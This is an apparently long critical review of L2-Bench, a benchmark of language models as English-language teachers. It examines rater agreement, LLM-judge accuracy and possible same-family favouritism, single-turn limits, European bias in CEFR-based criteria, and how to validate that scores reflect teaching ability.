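The low alpha may partly reflect teachers disagreeing for good reasons. If a model corrects every mistake in a learner's email, one teacher might fail the reply for not concentrating on the most important mistakes, while another might pass it because the learner has an exam next week and needs to know about all of them. But unclear criteria, haste and guesswork would also lower agreement, and alpha alone can't identify the cause. The team also treats the 89.8% raw agreement as a sign that the construct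 is clear. It is hard to see what result would have counted against the construct if low agreement is taken to show complexity and high agreement clarity.

To separate the two explanations, practitioners could mark the same replies again a month later without seeing their earlier verdicts. Those with considered views should mostly repeat their verdicts, even where they disagree with colleagues, while those who were guessing would often change theirs.

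If disagreements come from teaching philosophy, they should also be predictable. For instance, teachers who prefer learners to work out rules for themselves should keep failing replies that explain everything. The team found only tiny differences in ratings by practitioners' recruitment source, amount of experience or region. It did not compare ratings by teaching approach, so teaching philosophy could still explain the disagreements, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

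Discussion would also help, because a teacher who overlooked a sentence will usually concede the point when a colleague shows them the sentence, while one with a principled objection may not.

If the complexity explanation is right, a majority verdict would hide legitimate disagreement, and a model's score would partly measure how well it suits the most popular approach to teaching. The benchmark might then need separate scores for different approaches, or fewer points for criteria on which good teachers reasonably differ.

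### How good the judge is

To choose a judge, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 with several prompts. The judges marked Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to 48 tasks, and the team compared their verdicts with the practitioners' majority verdict. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a prompt that includes the reference answer and calls for only "true" or "false".

The figures for this judge in the main text differ from those in the appendix:

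| | Chosen judge, main text | Claude Sonnet 4.6, appendix | DeepSeek V3.2, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.746 | 0.719 | 0.746 |
| **Accuracy** | 92.3% | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| **Recall** | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| **F1** | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.942 |

Two figures in the main text are labelled differently in the appendix, where the kappa of 0.746 is DeepSeek's and the accuracy of 92.3% is the rate at which the Claude and DeepSeek judges agreed with each other. The main text's figures cannot all describe one set of verdicts, because its accuracy, recall and F1 together imply a kappa of about 0.84. 0.719 is the figure to cite for the chosen judge's agreement with practitioners, though it differs little from 0.746 and both are above the target.

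The team preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6 to DeepSeek as the judge mainly because it was more consistent. On five tasks with 76 criteria in total, Claude gave the same verdict on every criterion three times in a row, while DeepSeek did so on 94.7% of them. Consistency makes results easier to reproduce, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake.

The kappa also calls for some caution. The comparison covered 326 of the 875 criteria on the 48 tasks and required at least 67% of the practitioners to agree. It therefore excluded criteria on which they split evenly, which are probably among the hardest to judge. The team says that the judge matched or exceeded the consistency of human raters in most tests, but warns that the judge's kappa and the practitioners' alpha of 0.362 are not directly comparable. The warning is right, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's.

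The judge seems better at recognising passes than failures. The team wanted it to catch at least 80% of failures, since a missed failure could expose learners to poor material. But the published recall appears to be the share of practitioners' passes that the judge also passed. The judge's accuracy, precision and recall imply that practitioner majorities marked about 75 of the 326 criteria as failed, and that the judge marked about 16 of those as passed. On this estimate, it caught 78% of the failures, just short of the target.

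### Possible favouritism towards Claude

The judge belongs to the same family as the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.7. Language models sometimes score replies from their own family too highly, perhaps because the style is familiar. Even a small effect could matter here. The 48 tasks had about 18 criteria each. If these carried equal positive weights, passing one extra criterion in every four replies would raise a model's score by 1.4 points, which is Claude Opus 4.7's lead over GPT 5.4.

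The L2-Bench judge assesses each model's reply separately and decides on one criterion at a time, which leaves less room for subjective judgment than an overall mark would. The team also checked the Claude judge against a judge from another company, DeepSeek, and the two agreed on 92.3% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.764.

But every reply in these checks came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they cannot test whether the Claude judge is more lenient towards Claude than towards other models. The DeepSeek and Claude judges could agree closely on these replies and still disagree about GPT 5.4's.

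The two judges also ranked the 11 competencies differently by pass rate, with a rank correlation of only 0.20. The team explains that the pass rates were all high and close together, which makes their order unstable. That is reasonable, but the low correlation still gives little assurance that another judge would find the same strengths and weaknesses.

Some of the results suggest that any favouritism is limited. Claude Haiku 4.5, another model from the same family, came only seventh, and favouritism of a point or two would not explain the large gaps between the leading models and the two weakest. The doubt mainly concerns the top three places.

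The leaderboard's confidence intervals, as already mentioned, leave out judge error. The team calculates the standard error as follows:

standard error² = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / 3) / 1,000

The 3 is the number of times each model answers a task, and the 1,000 is the number of tasks. If the judge consistently favours Claude, it raises Claude's scores by a similar amount each time, which barely affects either variance. The interval stays narrow around a score that is too high, and adding tasks narrows it further.

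In the pilot paper, Edgell and colleagues planned to test for favouritism, and the July paper leaves a fuller audit to future work. In a good audit, practitioners would mark replies from several companies' models without knowing which model wrote each one. The team could then see whether the judge wrongly passes more of Claude's failures than other models'. The team could also have judge models from other companies score all nine models again, and report how much the rankings change.

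### What a single reply cannot show

Every L2-Bench task is one request and one reply. Edgell and colleagues explain that longer conversations would require them to recruit users, ask experts to play learners, or rely on unvalidated simulated learners. They would also have to score both the individual turns and the whole conversation. They add that many real requests, such as a teacher asking for a quick warm-up activity, need only one reply.

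This is a fair defence for most of the planning tasks, but a weak one for the tasks in which the model acts as a conversation partner. The shared criteria for that competency have positive weights totalling 28 points:

- using key language (6 points)
- responding in real time (8)
- taking account of what the learner said earlier (6)
- simplifying, or using the learner's first language, when the learner does not respond appropriately (8).

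Only the first can always be tested with a single message. A task could partly test the last two by including earlier turns as text. The judge cannot assess response time from a written reply, so its verdicts on that criterion provide no information about the models.

This is construct under-representation, and the team acknowledges that single-turn scores may underestimate or overestimate a model's ability to interact with learners. The team plans to add longer conversations in the next phase, and eventually audio. For now, a school choosing a chatbot for speaking practice should give little weight to the conversation scores.

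### Explanations that only look helpful

*Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper by members of the L2-Bench team, describes another kind of failure that the benchmark may miss, in which feedback appears helpful but is wrong or does not help the learner improve. It reports several such patterns from a preliminary evaluation of leading models but does not give how often each occurred, so it is more useful for identifying risks than for measuring them.

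The patterns include correcting so much that the learner cannot tell what matters, giving the right answer without a reason, and attending to grammar but not to whether the language suits the situation. A model may also apply the assumptions of one variety of English or one culture, or state an uncertain diagnosis as fact. In one of the paper's examples, a job application has perfect grammar but is too informal, and a model that checked only the grammar would tell the applicant it was fine.

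The paper also sets out six dimensions of good feedback. Only three of them have a matching criterion among those that L2-Bench's feedback tasks share:

| Dimension | Shared feedback criterion (points) |
|---|---|
| **Diagnosing the error accurately** | None |
| **Judging whether language suits the situation** | None |
| **Finding the cause of the error** | Estimates likely causes (5) |
| **Prioritising** | Covers only the most important areas (5); explains the choice (4) |
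| **Guiding improvement** | Gives explanations, models or hints (8); provides activities (7) |
| **Supporting self-regulation** | None |

Task-specific criteria may fill some of these gaps, and L2-Bench does have a criterion about self-regulated learning, but for a different competency.

Even where a criterion exists, a pass may not mean much. Knight and colleagues point out that a learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb may not know the form, may have misunderstood the context, or may have overlooked agreement with the subject. Each cause needs different help, but a model that picks the wrong one can still earn the 5 points. Over-correction also loses few points. The six shared feedback criteria, including one for praise, total 35 points, so a reply that fails only the one that limits feedback to the most important areas scores 30/35, or 86%.

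Some of the harm also builds up over time. If a learner makes three agreement errors in a paragraph, a teacher might say how many there are and ask the learner to find them. A model that corrects all three may look more helpful in a single exchange. After 20 such exchanges, the learner may have stopped checking their own writing, which no single-turn test would detect.

These failures also limit what agreement between the judge and practitioners can show. Knight and colleagues warn that teachers, as well as learners, often find such failures hard to detect. If practitioners and the judge both miss a plausible but wrong explanation, they will agree that it passes, and that agreement will raise the judge's kappa.

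Planting known errors would be a better test. Experts could write a second version of 100 good feedback replies, giving each one serious flaw, such as a wrong diagnosis, but the same length, tone and praise. The judge would then score both. If the flawed versions scored clearly lower, developers could have more confidence in the feedback scores. If the scores barely changed, the rubrics would need criteria for accuracy before anyone used them to choose a tutor.

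## European standards in other languages, regions and classrooms

L2-Bench's tasks mention 121 countries, but the benchmark's source frameworks all come from Europe, as do more than half of the practitioners who checked it. A lesson plan that suits a class in Milan may not work in Hanoi. Countries outside Europe have been adapting the CEFR for about twenty years, and their changes give some idea of which of its assumptions hold elsewhere.

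### How Japan, China and Vietnam adapted the CEFR

Japanese researchers began work on their own version of the CEFR, the CEFR-J, in a project from 2004 to 2007. Negishi explains in *The Development Process of the CEFR-J* (2011) that the CEFR suited Japanese learners of English fairly well, although some descriptors needed changing. The bigger problem was that most of these learners were at A1 or A2 and very few reached C1, so only the bottom four levels were of much use.

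The researchers therefore divided A1 into three sub-levels, and A2, B1 and B2 into two each. They also added a Pre-A1 level, because Japanese children must learn the Roman alphabet before they can read or write English, and the 2001 CEFR had no descriptors for that. At Pre-A1, for example, a learner can point to a letter on hearing its name. The new descriptors drew on Japanese exams, textbooks and schools' own lists of goals, and mention everyday topics such as after-school clubs. The researchers kept the CEFR's wording for C1 and C2 because they expected learners at those levels to use English internationally.

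Adding levels is easier than showing that people can tell them apart. Runnels, in *Examining the difficulty pathways of can-do statements*, asked 590 students at a Japanese university to rate the difficulty of 50 statements from the five A1 and A2 sub-levels. Only the statements about spoken interaction came out in the intended order. For spoken production, students rated the A2.1 statements as easier than those at A1.2 and A1.3. Most neighbouring sub-levels did not differ significantly, and Runnels suggests that five may be too many. The students were judging how hard the tasks seemed, so a test of what they could do might support the finer levels better. The CEFR's broader levels have had more support in Japan, where 360 students in an earlier study ranked a set of its statements in roughly the predicted order.

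China made larger changes. Its government issued China's Standards of English in 2018, with nine levels running from primary school pupils to advanced professional users. One aim was to put the country's many English exams on a common scale. The standards also have separate scales for translation and interpreting, which are a regular part of English courses in China.

Vietnam's framework, which the education ministry issued in 2014, stays much closer to the CEFR, with six levels that correspond to A1 to C2. The government used these levels mainly to set targets. It wanted school leavers to reach B1, and it required English teachers to have B2 in primary and lower secondary schools and C1 in upper secondary schools. Most teachers who took the first tests fell short. The requirements turned the framework into a pass-or-fail standard for teachers, although the CEFR was not meant for gate-keeping.

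The CEFR levels have also spread to other languages. The Japan Foundation's *CEFR level to be added for reference to JLPT score reports* describes how twelve experts linked the main test of Japanese for foreigners to the CEFR. Tokyo University of Foreign Studies is extending the CEFR-J, Japan's adaptation of the framework, to the 28 languages it offers as majors, according to its *CEFR-J x28 project*.

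### Assumptions about learners and classrooms

The CEFR was partly a response to Europeans moving between countries for work and study, and many of its lower-level descriptors concern travel, shopping and dealing with officials. A pupil in a Vietnamese village may never meet an English speaker and may need English mainly for the school-leaving exam.

Neil Jones, of Cambridge's examinations board, had taught in Japan and commented on a draft of the CEFR-J. Negishi reports his view that it would not be easy to explain the purpose of language learning to children there in terms of real-life actions. The draft contained tasks that make sense mainly in a classroom, such as giving a prepared talk. Brian North told Negishi that no descriptors of that kind had survived the development of the original CEFR.

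Critics make similar points about teaching methods. Adrian Holliday argued in *Appropriate Methodology and Social Context* (1994) that communicative methods, in which learners spend much of the lesson using the language with each other, developed in private language schools in Britain, Australasia and North America. Those schools taught small classes of motivated adults. State schools elsewhere may have 60 pupils, fixed rows of desks and a compulsory textbook. The Eaquals Framework's emphasis on learner autonomy can also cause difficulties where pupils and parents expect the teacher to set the goals and judge the results.

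Such arguments can turn into stereotypes. The relevant differences are often between schools rather than continents. Many Vietnamese pupils would presumably enjoy pair work, and many European pupils sit in large classes preparing for grammar exams.

Defenders of the CEFR reply that it describes proficiency without prescribing a teaching method, and that it was meant to be adapted. The 2001 text allows for versions "to suit local needs and yet still relate back to a common system", which fairly describes the CEFR-J. The CEFR also did not oblige Vietnam to require C1 of its teachers.

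This argument defends the CEFR well, but it is weaker as a defence of benchmarks based on the CEFR or on teacher frameworks. A teacher can ignore a descriptor that does not suit the class, but a model loses points if it ignores a criterion. L2-Bench's open licence allows a ministry or school to change the weights, which would restore some of that flexibility. However, someone would have to do that work, and most people will probably compare models by their published scores.

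### Global uptake as evidence

The *L2-Bench* paper answers the charge of regional bias by pointing out that people now use and adapt its source frameworks worldwide. It says the benchmark therefore reflects practices "stabilized through global uptake". Elsewhere, however, it warns that the frameworks may carry cultural and pedagogical assumptions that do not transfer to non-European traditions.

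The caution seems more justified than the claim. A framework can spread because powerful institutions ask for it, whether or not it suits classrooms. Vietnamese schools had little choice about the six levels. Learners need certificates at stated levels for universities and visas, whatever they or their teachers think of the descriptors. The British Council and Cambridge English, which wrote two of L2-Bench's source frameworks, also run international exams that help spread the levels.

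Adoption of a framework is better evidence that it fits when the adopters were free to change it. The Japanese researchers could have abandoned the CEFR's levels, but they kept them and divided the lower ones, which suggests that they found the broad scale useful. However, this evidence is about describing learners' English. A country can adopt B1 as a target and keep teaching through translation, so the spread of the CEFR is little evidence of how teachers should plan lessons or give feedback. The paper offers no comparable evidence for the teacher frameworks, which describe most of the work that L2-Bench tests.

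### Who rated the tasks

Of the 221 practitioners in L2-Bench's validation study, 122 were based in the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Poland or Germany. Nine were based in the United States, six each in Japan and Argentina, and four each in Indonesia and Brazil. No other country had more than four, so China and India, which have enormous numbers of English learners, were barely represented.

The practitioners came from 45 countries, so at least 76 of the 121 countries in the tasks had no practitioner based there. The team assigned tasks by professional expertise, not location, so a teacher in Italy could have rated the authenticity of a request from a school in Kenya. Some practitioners had probably worked abroad, but for many tasks a high rating may mean only that the request seemed plausible to someone without local experience.

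Practitioners in Japan rated the tasks 3.71 out of 5 for authenticity on average, compared with 4.42 overall. The Japanese average was below the team's target of 4.0, but it came from only 30 ratings by six people. The team says the samples from individual countries were too small for firm conclusions and the pattern is consistent with sampling variation.

Chance is not a very convincing explanation, though. If the six practitioners gave about five ratings each, the gap is roughly 3.5 standard errors, using the paper's estimates of how much practitioners and ratings vary. The team describes the effect as small, at 0.09. But by the formula in the paper's appendix, a difference this statistically significant between 30 ratings and about 1,400 others would need an effect size of at least about 0.3. The published figure may be a different statistic that shrinks when one group is much smaller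 than the other.

A real difference would not show that the tasks are poorly suited to Japan. With 45 countries, one or two are likely to look unusual. The six practitioners may have shared an employer or a professional network. And surveys have found that Japanese respondents choose the middle of a rating scale more often than Americans do, which would lower their average even if they thought the tasks realistic. Asking 50 teachers in Japan to rate tasks set in Japan and in Europe would help, because a general habit of choosing the middle would affect both sets.

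### Lesson patterns and cultural sensitivities

Assumptions about teaching matter most where they affect the score. One of L2-Bench's criteria for lesson planning gives 5 points for an appropriate sequence of activities and names three examples:

- presentation-practice-production, in which the teacher introduces some language and learners practise it before using it more freely
- engage-study-activate, a looser arrangement of similar stages
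- task-based teaching, in which learners carry out a task and then look at the language they needed.

British teacher trainers popularised the first two. Task-based teaching has a more mixed history, since N. S. Prabhu led one of its most influential early trials in schools in southern India between 1979 and 1984. The criterion introduces its list with "such as", so a judge may accept other patterns, but the list includes no lesson built around close reading, recitation or translation.

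Suppose a teacher with 55 pupils, one textbook for every three of them, and a translation exam in a month asks a model for a lesson plan. The model suggests reading a passage aloud, explaining it sentence by sentence, having the class repeat it, and finishing with exam questions. The teacher might find this plan more useful than a group project, but it could lose a quarter of the 64 points in the shared criteria for sequencing a lesson: 5 for its pattern, 6 for not balancing the form of the language with its use, and 5 for not helping pupils reflect on their learning.

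The benchmark has some protection against this. Another criterion gives 5 or 10 points for suiting the learning context, which includes "educational culture", and some task descriptions specify that teachers normally instruct from the front of the class. Perhaps the plan should also lose points if the pupils would learn more English from a different lesson, but only evidence about their learning could show whether they would.

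The universal criteria address culture mainly by penalising insensitivity. A reply loses 5 points, or 10 if it addresses a learner, when it is inappropriate given cultural sensitivities about matters such as food, relationships, holidays or geopolitics. The paper's example is mentioning pork in a Muslim setting. No universal criterion specifically rewards a reply for using a local story or explaining how people in a particular place politely refuse an invitation, and a lesson would lose no points for leaving such content out.

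Some task-specific criteria may reward cultural knowledge, and another shared criterion gives 8 points for activities likely to engage learners. Still, the Chinese teacher standards differ sharply in treating culture as something teachers should know and introduce. Cultural knowledge also matters in teaching English, because many learners in Nigeria or Singapore will use English mostly with people who speak a local variety, but L2-Bench covers only British and American English.

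### Do models do worse in poor classrooms?

Knight and Edgell report that the models performed noticeably worse on tasks set in places with few resources. They ask whether AI works best for learners who are already advantaged. The published scores provide only weak support for the first claim:

| Model | Low-resource tasks | High-resource tasks | Difference | Rough margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
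| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 85.7 | 86.6 | −0.9 | ±3.8 |
| **GPT 5.4** | 86.9 | 85.7 | +1.2 | ±3.9 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 81.3 | 84.3 | −3.0 | ±4.1 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 78.6 | 80.0 | −1.4 | ±4.2 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 78.2 | 78.8 | −0.6 | ±4.7 |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 77.1 | 78.7 | −1.6 | ±4.7 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 76.8 | 78.5 | −1.7 | ±5.0 |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 50.9 | 58.1 | −7.2 | ±7.0 |
| **Magistral Small** | 35.0 | 40.2 | −5.2 | ±7.7 |

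Only 39 of the 1,000 tasks specify a low-resource setting, compared with 151 that specify a high-resource one. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so those in the last column are estimated from each model's variation across the whole benchmark. Only Qwen3 32B's gap is larger than its margin, and only slightly. Eight of the nine models did worse on the low-resource tasks, but they all answered the same 39, so a few unusually hard tasks could have lowered every score.

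The scoring may also explain part of the gap. A model loses 10 points for assuming resources that the class does not have in a low-resource setting, but only 5 in a well-equipped one. On a rubric with 68 positive points, like the paper's example for lesson planning, a model that made this mistake on one task in five in both settings would score about 1.5 percentage points lower in the low-resource setting, which is about the size of most of the leading models' gaps. The heavier penalty is sensible, because a plan that needs the internet is useless without it, but it means that a model can score lower without making more mistakes.

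The weaker models seem to do worse when a task states the classroom's level of resources, whether rich or poor. Qwen3 32B averaged about 57% on the 256 tasks that do so and about 69% on the rest. Magistral Small averaged about 39% and 55%, while Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on the tasks that state resources. Smaller models may struggle with detailed requests, or these tasks may be harder for them in other ways. Either problem would matter more than the difference between rich and poor classrooms.

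Knight and Edgell also say that the models did worse with younger learners, but the five highest-scoring models did slightly better on tasks for primary pupils than on tasks for adults, by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

For a school with little money, the choice of model probably matters more than how well any one model adapts to a lack of equipment. GPT 5.4 and Qwen3 32B scored 36 points apart on the low-resource tasks.

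### Testing for regional bias

Comparing average scores cannot show whether a criterion is biased, because replies to tasks from one region may simply be worse. Differential item functioning analysis deals with this by comparing replies of similar overall quality. In this invented example, researchers take 100 replies to tasks set in Europe and 100 to tasks set in South-East Asia. They divide the replies into a high and a low group by their scores on the rest of the rubric, then count how many met each of two criteria:

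| Criterion | Score on the rest of the rubric | Met, Europe | Met, South-East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realistic timings** | High | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| **Realistic timings** | Low | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| **Appropriate lesson pattern** | High | 72 of 80 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| **Appropriate lesson pattern** | Low | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

Overall, 82% of the European replies and 58% of the Asian ones met the criterion on timings. This gap arises only because more of the Asian replies were weak. Equally good replies did equally well in both regions, so the gap isn't evidence of bias. On the criterion for lesson patterns, however, the Asian replies did 20 points worse than equally good European ones.

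The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the high and low groups into one number:

ratio = sum of (A × D / N) / sum of (B × C / N)

In each group, A and B are the numbers of European replies that met and failed the criterion, C and D are the corresponding numbers for South-East Asian replies, and N is the total. A ratio of 1 means that equally good replies from the two regions have the same odds of meeting the criterion. For timings the ratio is exactly 1. For lesson patterns it is (72 × 6 / 100 + 10 × 56 / 100) / (8 × 14 / 100 + 10 × 24 / 100), or about 2.8, so the odds are nearly three times as high for the European replies.

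The L2-Bench team could try this with its existing results, since more than 90% of the tasks name a country and many criteria apply to a large number of tasks, but the paper reports no such analysis. A high ratio would show only that a criterion needs checking. The models might really be worse at sequencing lessons for South-East Asian schools, in which case the criterion would be correctly measuring a real difference.

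The method may also miss a bias towards European lessons if the LLM judge or most of the rubric shares it, because the score used to match the replies would then have the same bias. To check for this, teachers in several regions could mark the same replies, and researchers could compare teachers who are equally strict on the other criteria. If teachers in Vietnam kept passing lesson patterns that equally strict teachers in Italy failed, the criterion would depend on a regional view of good teaching. This check would need perhaps a few hundred verdicts per region on each criterion, far more than the validation study collected outside Europe.

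### Teaching languages other than English

L2-Bench also assumes that lessons take place in English. Its developers expect general skills such as planning and sequencing to carry over to other languages, but think anything involving writing systems or conventions of conversation may need rethinking. Readability researchers have already faced this problem in Arabic, where they linked the CEFR to a scale designed for that language.

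Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) tested language models as tutors of ten African languages, including Amharic, Swahili and Zulu, in *AFRILANGTUTOR*. They built training dialogues from about 195,000 dictionary entries, because dictionaries exist even for many languages with little text online. GPT-5.2 scored the models' replies on four criteria. Before training on these dialogues, the best model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, averaged 59.9%. This training raised its average to 65.9%, and raised that of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 58.5% to 69.9%.

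A language's script can affect how well a model scores, but the effect depends on the model. Before training, Llama 3 averaged about 54% on Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script, and about 60% on the other eight languages. Gemma 3 had almost no gap.

These scores do not show how much worse models teach African languages than English, because the main results include no widely taught language for comparison. The study tested only small open models, and the tutors explained everything in English to English-speaking beginners. Native speakers checked samples of the generated data, but the scores depend on GPT-5.2's proficiency in languages such as Tigrinya. The criterion for cultural accuracy is still worth borrowing, because it rewards a tutor for teaching things like respectful forms of address, whereas L2-Bench's universal criteria only penalise cultural mistakes.

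Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, made the comparison that the African study lacks, but they tested knowledge about languages rather than teaching. They turned 192 entries in an atlas of language structures into multiple-choice questions, such as whether adjectives come before nouns, and covered 2,660 languages. GPT-4o averaged 36.7%, compared with 23.4% for random guessing. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 53.9%, although a model would have to know which answer that was.

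The average is low partly because most of the 2,660 languages have very few speakers and little text online. In a sample of 100 languages with fuller data, GPT-4o got 69.8% of the questions right for English but 25.4% for Maricopa, a Native American language. Accuracy correlated strongly (0.73) with a language's digital resources, which predicted accuracy better than region or language family did. Hebrew came first, and Thai, Vietnamese and Mandarin were also in the top ten. A European bias in a model's answers about languages may therefore be largely a bias towards languages with a lot of text online. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably score higher, but Arčon and colleagues found the same pattern in all three models they tested.

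Grammatical knowledge is only a small part of teaching, but gaps in a model's knowledge can affect English lessons too. In L2-Bench's feedback tasks, models have to find the cause of an error, which is often the learner's first language. A model that lacks facts about that language, such as that it has no articles, may tell the learner that they left out "the" through carelessness.

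## Evidence that a score reflects teaching ability

L2-Bench's developers asked practitioners whether its tasks were realistic and its rubrics adequate, and published the answers. Many benchmark developers do less. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Still, experts can approve of a question without knowing what a model's answer shows about its abilities. A claim about teaching ability needs further evidence, which can come from the pattern of scores across tasks, other measures of teaching, and what learners learn.

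### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini cut those to 522. Twenty-nine reviewers then chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Agreement on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded was only moderate (0.52 after correction for chance), so the percentages are approximate. The reviewed papers all predate the teaching benchmarks discussed here.

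About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a third compared models with people, and a similar share compared the results with those of a related benchmark. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Several of the review's eight recommendations apply to teaching benchmarks. Bean and colleagues advise developers to test separately whether a model can follow the answer format, and to allow retries. Doing so would have shown how many of the very low scores on the Luxembourgish exams and CLTE were due to formatting rather than language or teaching ability. Bean and colleagues also warn against reusing human exams uncritically. For example, a mathematics competition that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's score is weak evidence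 of how well it handles awkward ones. Teachers' exams may have a similar gap, because examiners have little reason to test things that every human candidate can do.

They also recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately and comparing the results with those from existing tests of similar abilities. L2-Bench reports separate scores for its 12 competencies, but the paper's main text does not compare them with scores from any other test of teaching.

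### One ability or twelve

*L2-Bench* reports that each of the nine models had significantly different average scores across the competencies. This does not show that the competencies are separate abilities, as an invented example with three models makes clear:

| | Planning | Feedback | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| **Model B** | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| **Model C** | 70 | 60 | 50 |

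The averages are 80, 70 and 60, but a single number for each model would predict the whole table. Conversation may simply be harder, or have a stricter rubric. A spelling test with a list of easy words and a list of hard words would produce the same pattern, even though it measures only one ability.

Evidence for separate abilities has to come from how scores vary together. If feedback is partly distinct from planning, some models should be better at feedback than their planning scores would predict. Psychologists study such patterns with the latent factor model:

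x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's test scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, and L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each ability. The last term, e, covers everything specific to one test, such as a confusing instruction.

Suppose all scores are standardized and share a single underlying ability, with a loading of 0.8 for feedback and 0.7 for planning. The correlation between feedback and planning should then be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If conversation has a loading of 0.6, it should correlate at 0.48 with feedback and 0.42 with planning. A much higher correlation between feedback and conversation, say 0.75, would suggest that they have something else in common, perhaps an ability to respond to a particular learner.

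### What 4,395 models showed

Kearns (2025) applied this approach to 4,395 open models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis released publicly in February 2026. The data were the models' scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The factor looks like general ability, but model size alone predicted 47% of the variation in this factor.

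Kearns thinks that factor models wrongly treat the effect of an AI model's size as an ability, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the AI model's size. The method also transforms the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as AI models grow. With these changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of size.

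The transformation, more than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The new model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival method, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

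For teaching benchmarks, the thesis is most useful as a warning that the number of abilities an analysis finds can depend on how the analyst scales the scores. Its adjustment for model size would also be hard to copy, since companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models. Developers could instead adjust for scores on general benchmarks, to see whether anything specific to teaching remains.

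### Why nine models are too few

The main text of *L2-Bench* contains no factor analysis, and one based on nine models would show little about how the twelve competencies are related. It would rely on 66 correlations between them, each estimated from only nine models. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.96, so the data could not distinguish two nearly identical abilities from two loosely related ones. Nine models also cannot show more than eight independent dimensions, however many exist.

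The two weakest models, Qwen3 32B and Magistral Small, account for about 77% of the variation in the nine overall scores. If both did badly at two competencies, those competencies would correlate strongly even if the other seven models ranked quite differently on each. GPT 5.4's low conversation score is an exception that could indicate a separate ability, but it could also come from the wrongly worded criterion about staying in role.

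Even 29 AI models may be too few. Kearns describes an earlier study of 29 models on 34 tasks, in which a three-factor model had a fit index of 0.70, below the 0.90 that researchers usually want as a minimum. Since the L2-Bench team has released its tasks and scoring program, other researchers could test a few hundred open models. They would need to choose varied ones, because many open models are slightly altered copies of others.

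### Measuring the same ability in two ways

A factor analysis could show that the feedback scores share a common factor, but not that this factor is skill at giving feedback. It might be reply length, or a style that the LLM judge scores highly. Researchers need to measure the same ability by a different method to find out. If the rubric works, its feedback scores should correlate with other measures of feedback skill (convergent evidence) and correlate less with measures of other abilities (discriminant evidence). In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two in a table of correlations that covers several traits, each measured by several methods.

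Suppose that researchers score 200 AI systems on feedback and lesson planning with rubrics. Trained observers also watch each system give feedback to learners, and watch a teacher use one of its lesson plans. The table shows two invented sets of results:

| Correlation between | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback by rubric and feedback by observation** | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| **Planning by rubric and planning by observation** | 0.65 | 0.40 |
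| **Feedback by rubric and planning by rubric** | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| **Feedback by observation and planning by observation** | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| **Feedback by rubric and planning by observation** | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| **Planning by rubric and feedback by observation** | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In Case A, the two measures of feedback agree well with each other and much less with either measure of planning. A developer could reasonably say that the rubric measures skill at giving feedback.

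In Case B, systems' rubric scores for feedback correlate far more strongly with their rubric scores for planning (0.80) than with observers' ratings of their feedback. General capability cannot fully explain this, because it should also make observers' ratings of the two skills correlate strongly, and they correlate at only 0.45. Something about the rubrics or the judge is probably raising both rubric scores for the same systems. Anyone looking only at the benchmark might take the 0.80 correlation as proof of a coherent "teaching ability".

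Low agreement can also result from unreliable observer ratings. If the observers saw each system for ten minutes and disagreed with each other, even a perfect rubric would correlate only modestly with their ratings. The researchers would need to report how reliable each measure was before attributing the correlation of 0.35 to a flaw in the rubric.

### An independent test of corrective feedback

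Live observation of 200 systems would be expensive, so a separate test of feedback is a more realistic comparison. Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, tested six models on 20 sentences based on mistakes that Croatian biotechnology students made in English. Fifteen sentences contained a total of 39 grammatical errors. The other five were grammatical but used everyday phrases instead of technical terms, such as "fat-liking colored substance" for a lipophilic pigment. Language specialists and a biotechnology expert checked the corrections.

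| Model | Grammatical errors corrected | Technical terms supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 97% | 79% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 97% | 79% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 97% | 58% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 47% |
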